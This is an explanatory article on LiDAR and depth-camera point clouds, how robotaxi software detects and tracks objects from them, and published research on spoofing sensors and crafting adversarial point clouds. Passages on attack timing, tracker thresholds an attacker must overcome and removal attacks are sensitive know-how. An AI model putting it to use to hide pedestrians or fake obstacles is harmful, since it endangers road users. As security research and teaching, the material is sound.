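# Point clouds from LiDAR and depth cameras, and attacks on them

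## How LiDAR and depth cameras produce point clouds

A point cloud is a set of 3D positions (x, y, z) that a sensor has measured on the surfaces around it. Many sensors also record a brightness and a time for each point. No lines or faces join the points. A parked car ten metres away appears as a scatter of dots along the side facing the sensor. The data doesn't label those dots as a car, so software has to identify it afterwards.

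Most of the point clouds that machines act on come from LiDAR and depth cameras. A LiDAR ("light detection and ranging") sensor measures distance by sending out laser light and detecting its reflection. A depth camera gives a distance for each pixel of an image. Robotaxis and a growing number of ordinary cars carry LiDAR, robots and drones carry either kind of sensor or both, and some phones contain a small depth sensor. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, traces the first LiDAR-like system to Hughes Aircraft in 1961. For most of the time since then, the main users were armed forces and scientists who surveyed the atmosphere, the land and the sea. Carmakers became interested after 2007, when driverless cars with LiDAR drove in a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA.

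A machine that navigates using a point cloud is vulnerable to anyone who can change the points. The first known attack on a LiDAR dates from 2015, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), a study that measured attacks on nine LiDAR models. Researchers have since added fake objects to point clouds and removed real ones. Whether these attacks succeed depends largely on how the sensor produces each point.

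### From one laser pulse to one point

Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a 200-gram rotating LiDAR named the JT16. Hesai's *JT16 16-Channel Mechanical Lidar User Manual* (2026) describes the measurement in three steps. A laser diode emits an ultrashort pulse. The pulse hits an object and some of the light comes back to an optical sensor. The electronics then compute the distance from the time between emission and receipt, the time of flight:

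d = c·t/2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time of flight. The result is divided by two because the light covers the distance twice. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of delay adds 15 cm of distance, and the echo from a wall 30 m away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. The JT16 has a typical accuracy of 3 cm, which corresponds to timing within a fifth of a nanosecond.

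Distance alone only places the surface somewhere on a sphere around the sensor. The direction comes from the LiDAR's own record of where the laser was pointing when it fired. Leaving out small corrections for the position of the beam inside the housing, the conversion in Ouster's *Coordinate System*, a reference page from an American manufacturer, is

x = d·cos(θ)·cos(φ)
y = d·sin(θ)·cos(φ)
z = d·sin(φ)

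where θ is the horizontal angle and φ the angle above the horizontal. Suppose the laser points 30° to the side and 10° upwards and the echo takes 200 nanoseconds. The distance is 30 m and the point lands at x = 25.6 m, y = 14.8 m, z = 5.2 m. Only the time came from the returning light. The two angles describe where the LiDAR fired, and the calculation takes for granted that the light came back from there.

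The echo is faint, and the electronics have to distinguish it from noise. According to Guo, most automotive LiDARs do this with a circuit that records when the detector's voltage rises past a threshold. If the threshold is too low, random fluctuations from sunlight trigger the circuit, and if it is too high, the circuit misses weak echoes. Guo's model sets the threshold at five times the standard deviation of the noise, so that a single comparison gives a false alarm less than three times in ten million. The circuit makes about 400 comparisons while it waits four microseconds, long enough for light to travel 600 m and back. Even then, in the worst case that Guo considers, 99.977% of the triggers are genuine echoes. These figures account only for random noise. A pulse from another laser also counts as an echo if it has the right wavelength and crosses the threshold at the right moment.

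Guo's equations also show why distant surfaces are hard to measure. A matte surface scatters the pulse over a hemisphere, so the share that returns to the lens falls with the inverse square of the distance. At 100 m it is a quarter of the share at 50 m, before any loss in the air. The reflected sunlight entering the lens stays roughly constant, because the detector views a larger patch of the surface as distance increases, which offsets the weaker light from each part of it. A laser beam aimed straight at the sensor avoids most of the scattering loss, which gives an attacker's pulse an advantage over a real echo.

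Manufacturers quote both a maximum range and a range for dark surfaces. The JT16 can record distances up to 100 m, but its range for a surface that reflects 10% of the light is 30 m, where it detects the surface half the time. Ouster (2026) gives a maximum of 500 m for its new flagship, the OS1 Max, and 200 m at 10% reflectivity.

The JT16 converts the strength of the echo to a reflectivity between 0 and 255%, where 100% is a perfectly white matte surface. Values above 100% come from retroreflectors, which send light back towards its source. The *VLP-16 User Manual*, for an early rotating LiDAR made by Velodyne, mentions that street signs, licence plates and lane markings stand out in this way. Engineers usually call the raw or calibrated brightness of a point its "intensity".

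One pulse can produce more than one echo, since part of the beam may hit a leaf or a raindrop while the rest continues to the wall behind. Each detected reflection is called a return, and the LiDAR's settings determine which returns become points. The JT16 reports one return per pulse, either the last or the strongest. The VLP-16 can report two, which doubles its output from about 300,000 to about 600,000 points a second. The choice of return matters in bad weather, because the last return is more likely to come from a solid surface. It also affects which false pulses become points.

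Most LiDARs automatically discard points closer than a minimum range, because the time of flight is so short there that small calibration errors overwhelm the measurement. The JT16's range begins at 15 cm. Ouster's *Minimum Range Threshold* describes a setting with three values, 0, 30 and 50 cm, of which 50 is the default. Earlier Ouster models had a limit built into the hardware. One family of attacks depends on this filtering, because a point moved close enough to the sensor disappears from the data.

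### Rotating, moving-mirror and flash LiDAR

A laser pointed in one direction gives one point per pulse. To cover a scene, a LiDAR must send pulses in many directions, and designs differ in how they do this.

A rotating LiDAR turns the lasers themselves. In the JT16, a motor spins 16 pairs of emitters and receivers through a full circle. At five turns a second, each laser fires every 0.6°, or 600 times per turn, so the 16 lasers together produce the 48,000 points a second in Hesai's specification. These points are sparse at a distance. The 16 beams spread over 40° vertically, so at 20 m the lines of points are about 93 cm apart, and the points along each line are 21 cm apart. A scan is all the points from one sweep of the field of view, and a standing adult at 20 m gets perhaps half a dozen points per scan. The OS1 Max has 256 beams over 45°. If they are evenly spaced, its lines at 20 m are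 only 6 cm apart.

Moving-mirror LiDARs keep the laser still and steer its beam with either a spinning mirror or a tiny vibrating one etched from silicon, called a micro-electro-mechanical system (MEMS) mirror. Less mass moves, so the device can be smaller and cheaper, but it usually covers a wedge in front of the car rather than a full circle.

A flash LiDAR does not scan at all. It lights the whole field of view with one broad pulse, and a grid of detectors times the echo in every direction at once, much as a camera takes a picture. Eye-safety rules cap the laser's power and the flash spreads that power thinly, so range suffers. Designers compensate by adding up the light of many flashes. *A 320x240 SPAD dToF Flash LiDAR sensor* belongs to this line of work: *A 320x240 SPAD dToF Flash LiDAR sensor combining TDC and multi-time-gating* (2026) reports a chip with 76,800 pixels and a range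 of 108 m. (A SPAD is a detector sensitive enough to respond to a single photon.)

The LiDAR market is divided by price. Rotating LiDARs are bulky and costly and are now used mainly on robotaxis and test vehicles, while moving-mirror types dominate production cars, according to Sigmaintell market research reported in 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026). The article's headline gives a fall in prices from $80,000 to $200. Hesai's average price in the second quarter of 2026 was 1,297 yuan, or about $190, some 35% less than a year before, according to 董 (2026) in *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年*. In the third quarter, Hesai shipped about 638,000 LiDARs for driver assistance and 92,000 for robots, according to 刘 (2026) in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*.

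LiDAR point density has risen while prices have fallen. Caixin Global (2026) describes a RoboSense car LiDAR with 2,160 lines, compared with 896 for Huawei's and more than 1,000 for Hesai's. RoboSense's chief executive says each line now costs 10 yuan, down from 10,000.

Security researchers instead divide LiDARs by generation. First-generation models such as the VLP-16 fire in a fixed pattern. New-generation models put most of the electronics on a chip, and many vary when they fire (timing randomisation) or mark their pulses so they can recognise them (pulse fingerprinting). *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* explains that one purpose of these features is to let several LiDARs work side by side without interference. As a side effect, they hinder attackers.

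Nearly all of these products time pulses. The main alternative, frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR, emits light continuously and raises its frequency at a steady rate. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing light has a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the delay. If the frequency climbs by 1 gigahertz every ten microseconds, a wall at 30 m gives a difference of 20 megahertz. The receiver compares the echo directly with the outgoing laser light, so sunlight and ordinary stray light do not disturb it. According to Guo, light from other devices does not disturb it either, as long as that light is not coherent with the sensor's own.

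### Correcting for the sensor's own motion

A LiDAR scan typically takes a tenth of a second, so a car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 2 m during one scan. If the beam hits the back of a stationary lorry early in the scan and the kerb beside it near the end, the raw data misplace the two by almost 2 m relative to each other. The error from turning grows with distance. A car rotating at 30° a second turns 3° during the scan, which causes a sideways error of about 1.6 m for an object 30 m away.

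Software corrects this by moving every point to where the sensor would have measured it at one common instant. It needs the time of each point and the vehicle's movement during the scan. The JT16 timestamps its data to the microsecond and sends readings from a built-in motion sensor 200 times a second. From these readings, the software estimates how far the sensor moved and turned between each point's time and the common instant, then rotates and shifts the point by that amount.

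This corrects only for the sensor's own motion, so an oncoming car at 20 m/s still smears by up to 2 m. An error in the motion estimate also bends every surface in the scan. Flash LiDARs largely avoid motion distortion because they measure the whole scene at once.

### Three kinds of depth camera

A depth camera produces an image in which each pixel holds a distance. To get a point cloud, software projects each pixel outwards along its line of sight. With a focal length f in pixels and a depth Z, a pixel u columns to the right of the image centre becomes a point at X = u·Z/f. The same formula gives the height, using rows instead of columns. For f = 600, a pixel 150 columns to the right of the centre with a depth of 3 m becomes a point 75 cm to the right.

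A depth image records one surface along each line of sight and nothing behind it, so many engineers call it "2.5D" data. Mehta, Sharma and Thiyagarajan (2025) note in *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy* that the format depends on the task: a program that labels each pixel can treat the depth image as a picture, while a robot that has to grasp something needs the point cloud.

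#### Time-of-flight cameras

A time-of-flight camera lights the scene with an LED or laser and measures the delay at every pixel. Some models time short pulses, and the line between those and a small flash LiDAR is thin. Many others make the light brighten and dim in a steady rhythm, and measure how far the rhythm of the returning light lags behind. The lag is a phase φ, an angle that runs from 0 to 2π over one cycle. At a modulation frequency f (a different f from the focal length above), a lag of φ means a delay of φ/(2πf). Putting that delay into d = c·t/2 gives

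d = c·φ/(4πf)

which is also the form in *Midinfrared Semiconductor Photonics* (2025), a survey of laser technology. Each pixel finds the phase by collecting light in four time slots a quarter of a cycle apart and comparing the amounts. Steady background light adds equally to all four and drops out of the comparison, although it still brings noise and can fill the pixel to capacity.

Phase measurements are ambiguous because the lag returns to zero after each full cycle. At 20 megahertz this happens every 7.5 m, so a surface at 9 m gives the same reading as one at 1.5 m. Cameras resolve this by measuring at two frequencies. At 25 megahertz the cycle is 6 m, and the surface at 9 m reads 3 m. Within 30 m, the only distance that fits both readings is 9 m. Because the camera infers the distance from both readings, light that disturbs one of them can shift the result by a whole cycle.

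#### Structured light

A structured-light camera projects a stored pattern, usually infrared dots or stripes, and photographs it from a short distance to the side of the projector. Each dot appears at a known place in the image when it lands on a flat wall at a known distance, and shifts to one side when it lands on a nearer surface. The projector, camera and dot form a triangle with one known side and two known angles, from which the software computes the depth. Microsoft's first Kinect, a gaming accessory released in 2010, worked this way.

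The calculation works only if the software can identify each dot it detects, so the pattern varies from place to place to make each small neighbourhood of dots unique. Bright sun can wash the pattern out.

#### Stereo

Stereo cameras need no light of their own. Two cameras sit side by side, and software searches the right-hand image for each small patch of the left-hand one. The same feature appears at slightly different columns in the two pictures, and the difference, the disparity, is large for near objects and small for distant ones:

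Z = f·B/disparity

B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 600 pixels and B = 5 cm, a surface at 3 m has a disparity of 10 pixels, and a surface at 1 m has a disparity of 30 pixels.

A one-pixel error in disparity shifts the measured surface much more at long range than at short range. At 1 m, measuring 29 pixels instead of 30 puts the surface about 3 cm too far away. At 3 m, measuring 9 pixels instead of 10 puts it 33 cm too far away, and at 10 m, measuring 2 instead of 3 puts it 5 m too far away. For small errors, the shift grows with the square of the distance. Good software matches to a fraction of a pixel, which reduces all these shifts without changing their proportions. Placing the cameras farther apart also helps, but makes the device larger.

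Wrong matches cause larger depth errors than imprecise ones. A blank white wall has no features to match, and a fence has many that look alike. If the slats are 4 pixels apart in the image and the software matches a slat with its neighbour, a fence at 3 m appears to be at 2.1 m or 5 m, depending on which neighbour it picks. Some stereo cameras project a speckle of infrared dots to give blank walls some texture. Unlike structured-light cameras, they can use any such pattern without having it stored in advance, as long as it is visible in both images.

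### Errors that need no attacker

All of these sensors make mistakes in ordinary use. A laser beam widens by roughly a milliradian as it travels, so it is about 10 cm wider at 100 m. When the beam straddles the edge of a lorry, part of the light returns from the lorry and part from the road behind, and the sensor may report a point in between, where there is only air. Bright retroreflectors can bounce light back and forth, producing echoes at false distances. Hesai offers filters for stray points, in-between points and repeated reflections on certain models, and leaves the buyer to judge whether they are safe to switch on.

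Rain, fog and dust send back weak echoes from close to the sensor and weaken the echoes from objects farther away. Software can discard many of these false echoes with an intensity threshold, but the threshold may also remove a dark object. Glass lets most of the light through, so the sensor records whatever is behind the pane. At a slant, the pane acts as a mirror. If the light travels 10 m to the glass and another 5 m to a parked car, the LiDAR measures the travel time correctly but wrongly places the car 15 m away in the direction of the glass.

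Time-of-flight cameras have a similar problem in the corner of a room, where light reaches a pixel both directly and by way of the other wall, and the mixture makes the measured distance too long. Sunlight also interferes with them outdoors. A camera might emit 1 watt of light, while the sun delivers about 50 watts to each square metre of the scene, even after a filter removes the colours the camera doesn't use.

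| Sensor | Range | Density | Cost | Sunlight | Rain and glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating LiDAR (OS1 Max) | 200 m on dark surfaces, 500 m maximum | 256 lines; chip handles up to 10.4 million points/s | High for the type | Shortens range | Weak false echoes; glass missed or mirrored |
| Small rotating LiDAR (JT16) | 30 m on dark surfaces, 100 m maximum | 16 lines, 48,000 points/s | Lower | Range specified up to 100,000 lux, roughly full sun | As above |
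| Car LiDAR, mostly moving-mirror | 200 m or more | Often over 100 lines, 2,160 in the densest | About $200 | Shortens range | As above |
| Flash LiDAR (2026 research chip) | 108 m | 320 × 240 | Low if made in volume | Harder, as the light is spread thin | As above |
| Time-of-flight camera | Usually a few metres | One depth per pixel | Low enough for phones | Poor | Glass and corners distort depth |
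| Structured light | A few metres | Set by the pattern | Low enough for game consoles | Poor | Pattern breaks up on glass and drops |
| Stereo | Error grows with distance squared | One depth per matched pixel | Two ordinary cameras | Good, apart from glare | Matches reflections; drops on the lens |

### What attackers exploit

Almost every attack relies on the fact that an active sensor, one that supplies its own light, accepts other light that resembles it. To pass as a return to a plain pulsed LiDAR, light needs little more than the right wavelength, enough brightness and arrival inside the time window. Guo lists both pulsed and phase-measuring sensors as open to interference from other devices. FMCW and pulse fingerprinting make imitation harder.

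Every sensor in the table infers depth from an assumption. For a LiDAR or time-of-flight camera, the assumption is that the light went straight out and came straight back. Stereo cameras rely on similar patches in two images showing the same part of the scene. Someone who breaks the assumption, for instance with a mirror, can produce a false depth without sending the sensor any signal of their own. Neither FMCW nor fingerprinting helps, because the light is the sensor's own.

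Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals that it records as real measurements. An injection attack adds points where no surface exists, to make the machine brake or swerve for an object that is not there. A removal attack deletes or displaces the points of a real object, so that the machine may drive into it. Displacement is often enough, because the displaced points no longer outline a pedestrian, for example, and any that fall inside the sensor's minimum range disappear from the point cloud.

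An attacker's control over false points depends on timing. If an attacker 50 m from a LiDAR wants to create a false point at 10 m, the pulse must arrive 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. Light takes 167 nanoseconds to travel 50 m, so the attacker must send the pulse 100 nanoseconds before the LiDAR fires, which is possible only if the firing is predictable. Relaying the LiDAR's own light back cannot place a point nearer than the attacker. An attack that follows the LiDAR's firing sequence, and can therefore place each false point, is called a synchronised attack.

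In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, in a grey-box attack partial knowledge, and in a black-box attack none. These terms can mislead because the system could be either the sensor or the object detector, the program that finds cars and people in the sensor's data. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* classifies synchronised attacks as white-box with respect to the LiDAR, since they need its scanning pattern in advance, and unsynchronised ones as black-box. Some of the synchronised attacks it discusses are black-box with respect to the detector, because they simply imitate the shape of a car, so an attack described as black-box may still require considerable knowledge of the sensor.

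The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended error. Definitions of an attempt and an error vary between studies, which can change the rate a great deal. One study may count individual scans in which the detector misses a pedestrian, while another may count whole drives that end in a collision. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 90% of scans, and scans were independent, it would miss the pedestrian for a full second, or ten scans in a row, only about 35% of the time. The true figure could be a good deal higher and has to be measured over the full second, because an attack that works in one scan will often work in the next, a tenth of a second later.

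## What a robotaxi does with a point cloud

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars. Its fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November 2026, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That month, a spokesperson said Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week, a figure collected by the forecasting site FutureSearch. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

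Waymo's service covers 15 metropolitan areas, but for now only on ordinary streets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that California barred the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November because they kept driving into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

Waymo's newest vehicles carry 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs, 6 radars and a set of microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 m away (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation, which is still in service, has 29 cameras and 5 LiDARs, according to the news site Electrek. Waymo (2026) says the cameras read traffic lights and signs, the radars measure speed as well as distance, and the LiDARs supply the 3D shape of the scene. Radar also copes better with rain and snow. The short-range LiDARs add accurate distances to the camera images where centimetres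 matter, such as beside pedestrians and opening car doors.

### How many points land on a person

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from Waymo's cars. Each car had five LiDARs. In the released data, the one on the roof reaches 75 m and the four around the body reach 20 m. Together they scan ten times a second and produce an average of 177,000 points per scan.

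The roof LiDAR has 64 beams and measures in about 2,650 directions per turn, 0.1358° apart, according to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated attacks built on the dataset. That makes about 170,000 rays per scan, some of which go into the sky and produce no return.

A person 0.5 m wide takes up 2.9° of the circle at 10 m, and 2.9 divided by 0.1358 gives 21 columns of points. At 40 m the same person takes up 0.72°, or 5 columns. The beams cover 20° from top to bottom, so if they are evenly spaced, neighbouring rows are about 0.32° apart. For someone 1.7 m tall, that gives:

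| Distance | Columns | Rows | Points at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 21 | 31 | 650 |
| 20 m | 11 | 15 | 160 |
| 40 m | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 75 m | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The real point counts are lower, because a person doesn't fill a rectangle and dark clothes return weak echoes. The count falls with the square of the distance, so an attacker has far fewer points to remove or imitate at 40 m than at 10 m.

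### From points to boxes

The software first corrects the points for the car's motion and converts them to one coordinate system fixed to the car. It can also filter out some false points at this stage. The dataset records how far each returning pulse is stretched beyond its normal width, and Sun and colleagues found that a return that is both weak and stretched is a strong sign of dust, fog or rain. This test would not filter out a short, bright pulse from another laser.

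Next, the software groups the points. Sun and colleagues used PointPillars, a published object detector that divides the ground into square cells and treats each cell as the base of a vertical pillar. Their grid has 512 by 512 cells, each 33 cm wide, and reaches 85 m in every direction. A small neural network summarises the points in each pillar as a list of numbers. The result resembles a picture of the scene from above, in which a car covers about 14 by 6 cells and a pedestrian two or three cells in each direction.

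At this stage, the grid marks each cell only as full or empty and doesn't identify objects. If an attack removes every point on a pedestrian, the cells where the pedestrian stands look the same as open road. Injected points fill cells just as real ones do, because the grid doesn't record where the light came from.

A second, larger network scans this picture for patterns that resemble cars or people. For each candidate, it outputs a box with a position, length, width, height and heading, along with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An attacker can therefore remove a box by hiding an object, or add one by injecting points that resemble something in the training data.

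The usual measure of a detector is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower scores raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP averages precision over all levels of recall:

AP = 100 · ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r, and a perfect detector scores 100. A box counts as a match if the volume of its overlap with the true box, divided by the volume of their union, is at least 0.7 for a vehicle or 0.5 for a pedestrian.

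In the 2019 tests, AP fell from 82.3 within 30 m to 35.7 beyond 50 m for vehicles, and from 71.3 to 47.0 for pedestrians. When Sun and colleagues compared the boxes only as seen from above, the vehicle AP beyond 50 m was 64.8, so many boxes were in roughly the right place but had the wrong height. Attack researchers who use the stricter test, which includes height, would count such a car as hidden.

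Detectors have improved a lot since then. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo model with 483 million parameters, pre-trained on 50 million driving examples. On the dataset's validation recordings, it reaches an AP of 87.5 for pedestrians, compared with 70.6 for PointPillars.

### Combining the sensors

STELLAR also combines the sensors' data before it detects objects, a process called sensor fusion. Separate networks convert the LiDAR points, camera images and radar data into grids seen from above. The camera images need an extra step that estimates the distance to each part of the picture. The model then joins the numbers from all the grids into one list for each cell, and one large network computes the boxes from the combined grid.

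This design has no explicit rule for resolving disagreements between the sensors. If the LiDAR data contain a car and the camera images show an empty road, the outcome depends on the weights that the network learned in training, where such conflicts were probably rare. Li and colleagues tested the model on ordinary recordings, so their scores don't show how it would handle a conflict. The network might lower the confidence score of a false object or leave it unchanged. If an object is hidden from the LiDAR, the network might still detect it in the camera images, but it would also have to get the distance from them.

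The model can also take in a map of small surface patches, built from earlier LiDAR and camera data. The map can help with buildings and kerbs, but it doesn't include pedestrians. Besides boxes, STELLAR can predict what occupies each cell, so it may still register an object that the detector draws no box around.

### Tracking and prediction

A tracker links the boxes from successive scans, so that ten detections in a second are treated as the same car and its speed can be estimated. Sun and colleagues published a simple tracker that ignores boxes scoring below 0.2, predicts where each known object would be at constant velocity, and pairs each prediction with a new box if the two overlap by at least 0.5.

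Each track has a score from 0 to 3. A match adds the score of the new box, and a scan without a match subtracts 0.3. The tracker reports an object to the rest of the system only when the track's score is high enough.

Suppose an attack hides a car with a well-established track for three scans. The track's score drops from 3 to 2.1, and the tracker keeps reporting the car at its predicted position. The score would reach zero only after ten missed scans, or one second. If a false car appears in one scan with a score of 0.6, its score falls back to zero within two more scans. Most errors that last for a single scan therefore have little effect on trackers of this kind.

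They are less effective against errors that come and go. If the detector finds an object with score s in a share p of the scans, the track score rises on average when

p > 0.3 / (0.3 + s)

The detector has to find a false object that scores 0.6 in more than one scan in three for the object to keep its track. A real car that normally scores 0.9 keeps its track if it is detected in more than a quarter of scans, so a removal attack has to hide the car in over three-quarters of them.

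The overlap rule also limits how far a false object can jump. Two boxes of equal size and heading still overlap by 0.5 when one has shifted by a third of its length. A false pedestrian in a box 90 cm long must therefore appear within 30 cm of its predicted position, and a false car within about 70 cm to either side. A larger jump starts a new track. Commercial trackers use other thresholds, but a longer wait before accepting an object still filters out more false ones and delays the reaction to a child who runs into the road.

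Newer detectors do some of this work themselves. STELLAR uses the current scan and three earlier ones, so it may still find an object that has just disappeared. False points also stay in its input for longer. In a test with LiDAR alone, Li and colleagues found that going from two scans to four raised the detection score from 73.3 to 75.7, while going from four to eight added only 0.7. (This score is stricter than AP: it includes objects with five or fewer points and gives less credit for a wrong heading.)

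Prediction software then estimates where each tracked object will go over the next few seconds. This can magnify small position errors. If a parked car appears to shift sideways by 10 cm in one scan, its apparent speed is 1 m/s, which would put it 3 m away after three seconds, perhaps in the robotaxi's lane. Trackers smooth out single jumps, but a steady drift over many scans looks like real motion.

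In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes moving false objects more useful to an attacker than stationary ones. Faking a car within 5 m of a modern LiDAR is difficult, but a moving fake at medium range only has to look as if it will cross the robotaxi's path. When the robotaxi misses an object, it has no track to extend and predicts a clear road.

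### Position, planning and braking

The car also has to know where it is. Self-driving cars usually combine satellite positioning with a detailed map, and many match the shapes in the LiDAR scan to that map. An extra or missing parked car does little harm because the match relies on thousands of points from buildings, kerbs and poles. If the match fails, the car misjudges the position of every lane. An error of half a metre to the side can make a correctly detected vehicle beside the lane seem to be inside it.

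The planner uses the predicted paths, the map and the route to compute a path and speed that avoid a collision. If the car detects an object in its lane that isn't there, it brakes or swerves, and another vehicle may hit it from behind. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, the effect depends on how long the pedestrian goes undetected.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 26 m to stop, 7.5 m before braking and 19 m while braking. If it detects a pedestrian at 40 m, it stops with 14 m to spare. If an attack hides the pedestrian for one more second (ten scans), the car is 25 m away when it detects them and hits them at about 4 m/s. After two seconds, it is 10 m away and hits them at 14 m/s. For a car that starts at 15 m/s, extending an attack from ten scans to twenty could therefore turn a near miss or minor collision into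 a fatal collision.

A crash on 8 May 2026 shows that losing something from view can be dangerous even without an attacker. A Waymo stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled by hand, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts from the recall filing that the intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had detected the officer's signal, but Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an instruction while the person who gave it was out of sight, according to the Vietnamese newspaper article *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo has since updated the software.

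### Do cars need LiDAR?

Tesla, which is also expanding its robotaxi service, uses cameras without LiDAR. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has long argued that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a good enough neural network should suffice, and that LiDAR is an expensive extra. In August 2025 he added that using more sensors can make a car less safe, because when data from the LiDAR and the cameras conflict, the software may rely on the wrong one.

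Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads onboard engineering at Waymo, told a conference in mid-August 2025 that LiDAR and radar provide "an additional safety net" (Fortune, 2025). LiDAR emits its own light, so it works on dark roads, and Waymo says LiDAR and radar can take over when rain, dirt or ice limits a camera's view.

The cost argument is much weaker now that a car LiDAR sells for about $200, although the rotating models on robotaxis cost more. Musk's point about disagreement between sensors is harder to answer. For example, LiDAR spoofing can put a false car in the point cloud that contradicts the camera images, and the software has to handle the conflict. A car without LiDAR is immune to that attack, but it loses a way to notice when its cameras have misjudged a distance, and cameras can be attacked too.

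Test scores don't settle the matter. A mid-sized version of STELLAR scored 74.9 on the stricter measure with LiDAR alone, 75.7 with cameras added, and 76.1 with the map added as well. So cameras contribute little to finding boxes when LiDAR is present, but Li and colleagues did not test cameras alone. The benchmark also favours LiDAR, because people drew its 3D boxes on LiDAR data and the scoring leaves out objects that no LiDAR point hit.

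Waymo's results on the road are good, but we can learn little from them about any one sensor. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than an average human driver over 220 million miles up to March 2026, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*. In California it reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, though Hubbard notes that this count includes any contact, however minor. These figures reflect the whole system, including the maps, the software and the remote staff who stepped in about four times per hundred rides. Waymos also entered closed freeway lanes in eleven incidents in October and November, despite having four or five LiDARs each. LiDAR is valuable as an independent check on distance, but these results don't prove that a car needs it to drive safely.

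### Other machines that steer by point clouds

Delivery and warehouse robots, drones, humanoid robots and many vacuum cleaners also use LiDAR or depth cameras to avoid obstacles and navigate. About one in eight of the LiDARs that Hesai shipped in the third quarter of 2026 went into robots. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that ground robots and drones usually plan around nearby obstacles as they go, while self-driving cars also track objects and predict their motion. A simple robot may therefore stop for a few false points that a robotaxi's tracker would discard, though an unnecessary stop does much less harm at walking pace.

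## Altering the points in a data file

In the easiest attack to study, a researcher moves or adds some points in a stored point cloud and runs the software on the altered file, without needing a laser. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) started this line of research with *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, which they presented at a computer vision conference in 2019. Researchers had known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Engineers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. Xiang and colleagues wanted to know whether neural networks that process 3D data have the same weakness.

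### The network and the test objects

They attacked PointNet, a neural network that recognises single objects. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, designed it to read a list of points directly, and Charles Qi also co-wrote the attack paper. PointNet passes each point separately through the same small network, h, which turns its coordinates into 1,024 numbers. For each of the 1,024 positions, it keeps only the largest value that any point produced, a step called max pooling. A final network, g, converts these maxima into one score per category:

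scores = g( max{h(p₁), h(p₂), …, h(pₙ)} )

Reordering the points doesn't change the result, and neither does removing a point that supplies none of the maxima. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply at least one maximum "critical points" and found that they roughly trace the object's skeleton.

This makes PointNet very tolerant of random damage. When Qi and colleagues deleted half the points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. Deliberate damage lowers accuracy much more. In *DUP-Net*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested an attack that deletes the most influential points first, and losing 200 of 1,024 points cut accuracy from 88.3% to 39.1%.

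The test objects come from ModelNet, a collection of computer-drawn 3D models that Wu, Song and colleagues assembled in *3D ShapeNets* (2014). The version called ModelNet40 has 12,311 models in 40 categories, such as airplanes, bottles and chairs. Software scatters 1,024 points evenly over the surface of each model and scales the object to fit inside a ball of radius 1. PointNet identifies 89.2% of the test objects correctly.

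These point clouds are much cleaner than a LiDAR scan. They include the back and underside of the object, have no measurement noise, and contain no road or neighbouring car to separate the object from.

### Finding a small change that works

Xiang and colleagues chose the wrong answer in advance. They took 25 objects from each of ten categories and tried to make PointNet assign each one to each of the other nine, which gives 2,250 attempts. For an object x and a target category t, their program looks for an altered point cloud x′ that minimises

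f(x′) + λ·D(x, x′)

f(x′) = max{0, (highest score of any other category) − (score of t)}

The first term, f, measures how far PointNet is from the wrong answer. If a bottle scores 8 as a bottle and 3 as a vase, f is 5 for the target "vase", and it reaches zero once "vase" has the top score. The second term, D, measures how much the points have changed, and the weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program tries ten values of λ and keeps the smallest change that fools the network.

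This is a white-box attack because the program uses PointNet's internal weights to calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to move each point to improve the attack fastest. The program moves each point a small step in that direction and repeats the calculation.

### Three ways to measure the change

If every new point corresponds to an old one, the natural measure is the L2 distance. It squares the distance that each point moved, adds up the squares and takes the root:

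L2 = √( Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − s′ᵢ‖² )

Added points have no counterpart in the original, so Xiang and colleagues also used two measures that compare each point y of the altered cloud S′ with the nearest point x of the original cloud S. The Hausdorff distance takes the worst case and the Chamfer distance takes the average:

Hausdorff = max over y in S′ of ( min over x in S of ‖x − y‖² )

Chamfer = average over y in S′ of ( min over x in S of ‖x − y‖² )

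(Other authors often leave out the square or measure in both directions.)

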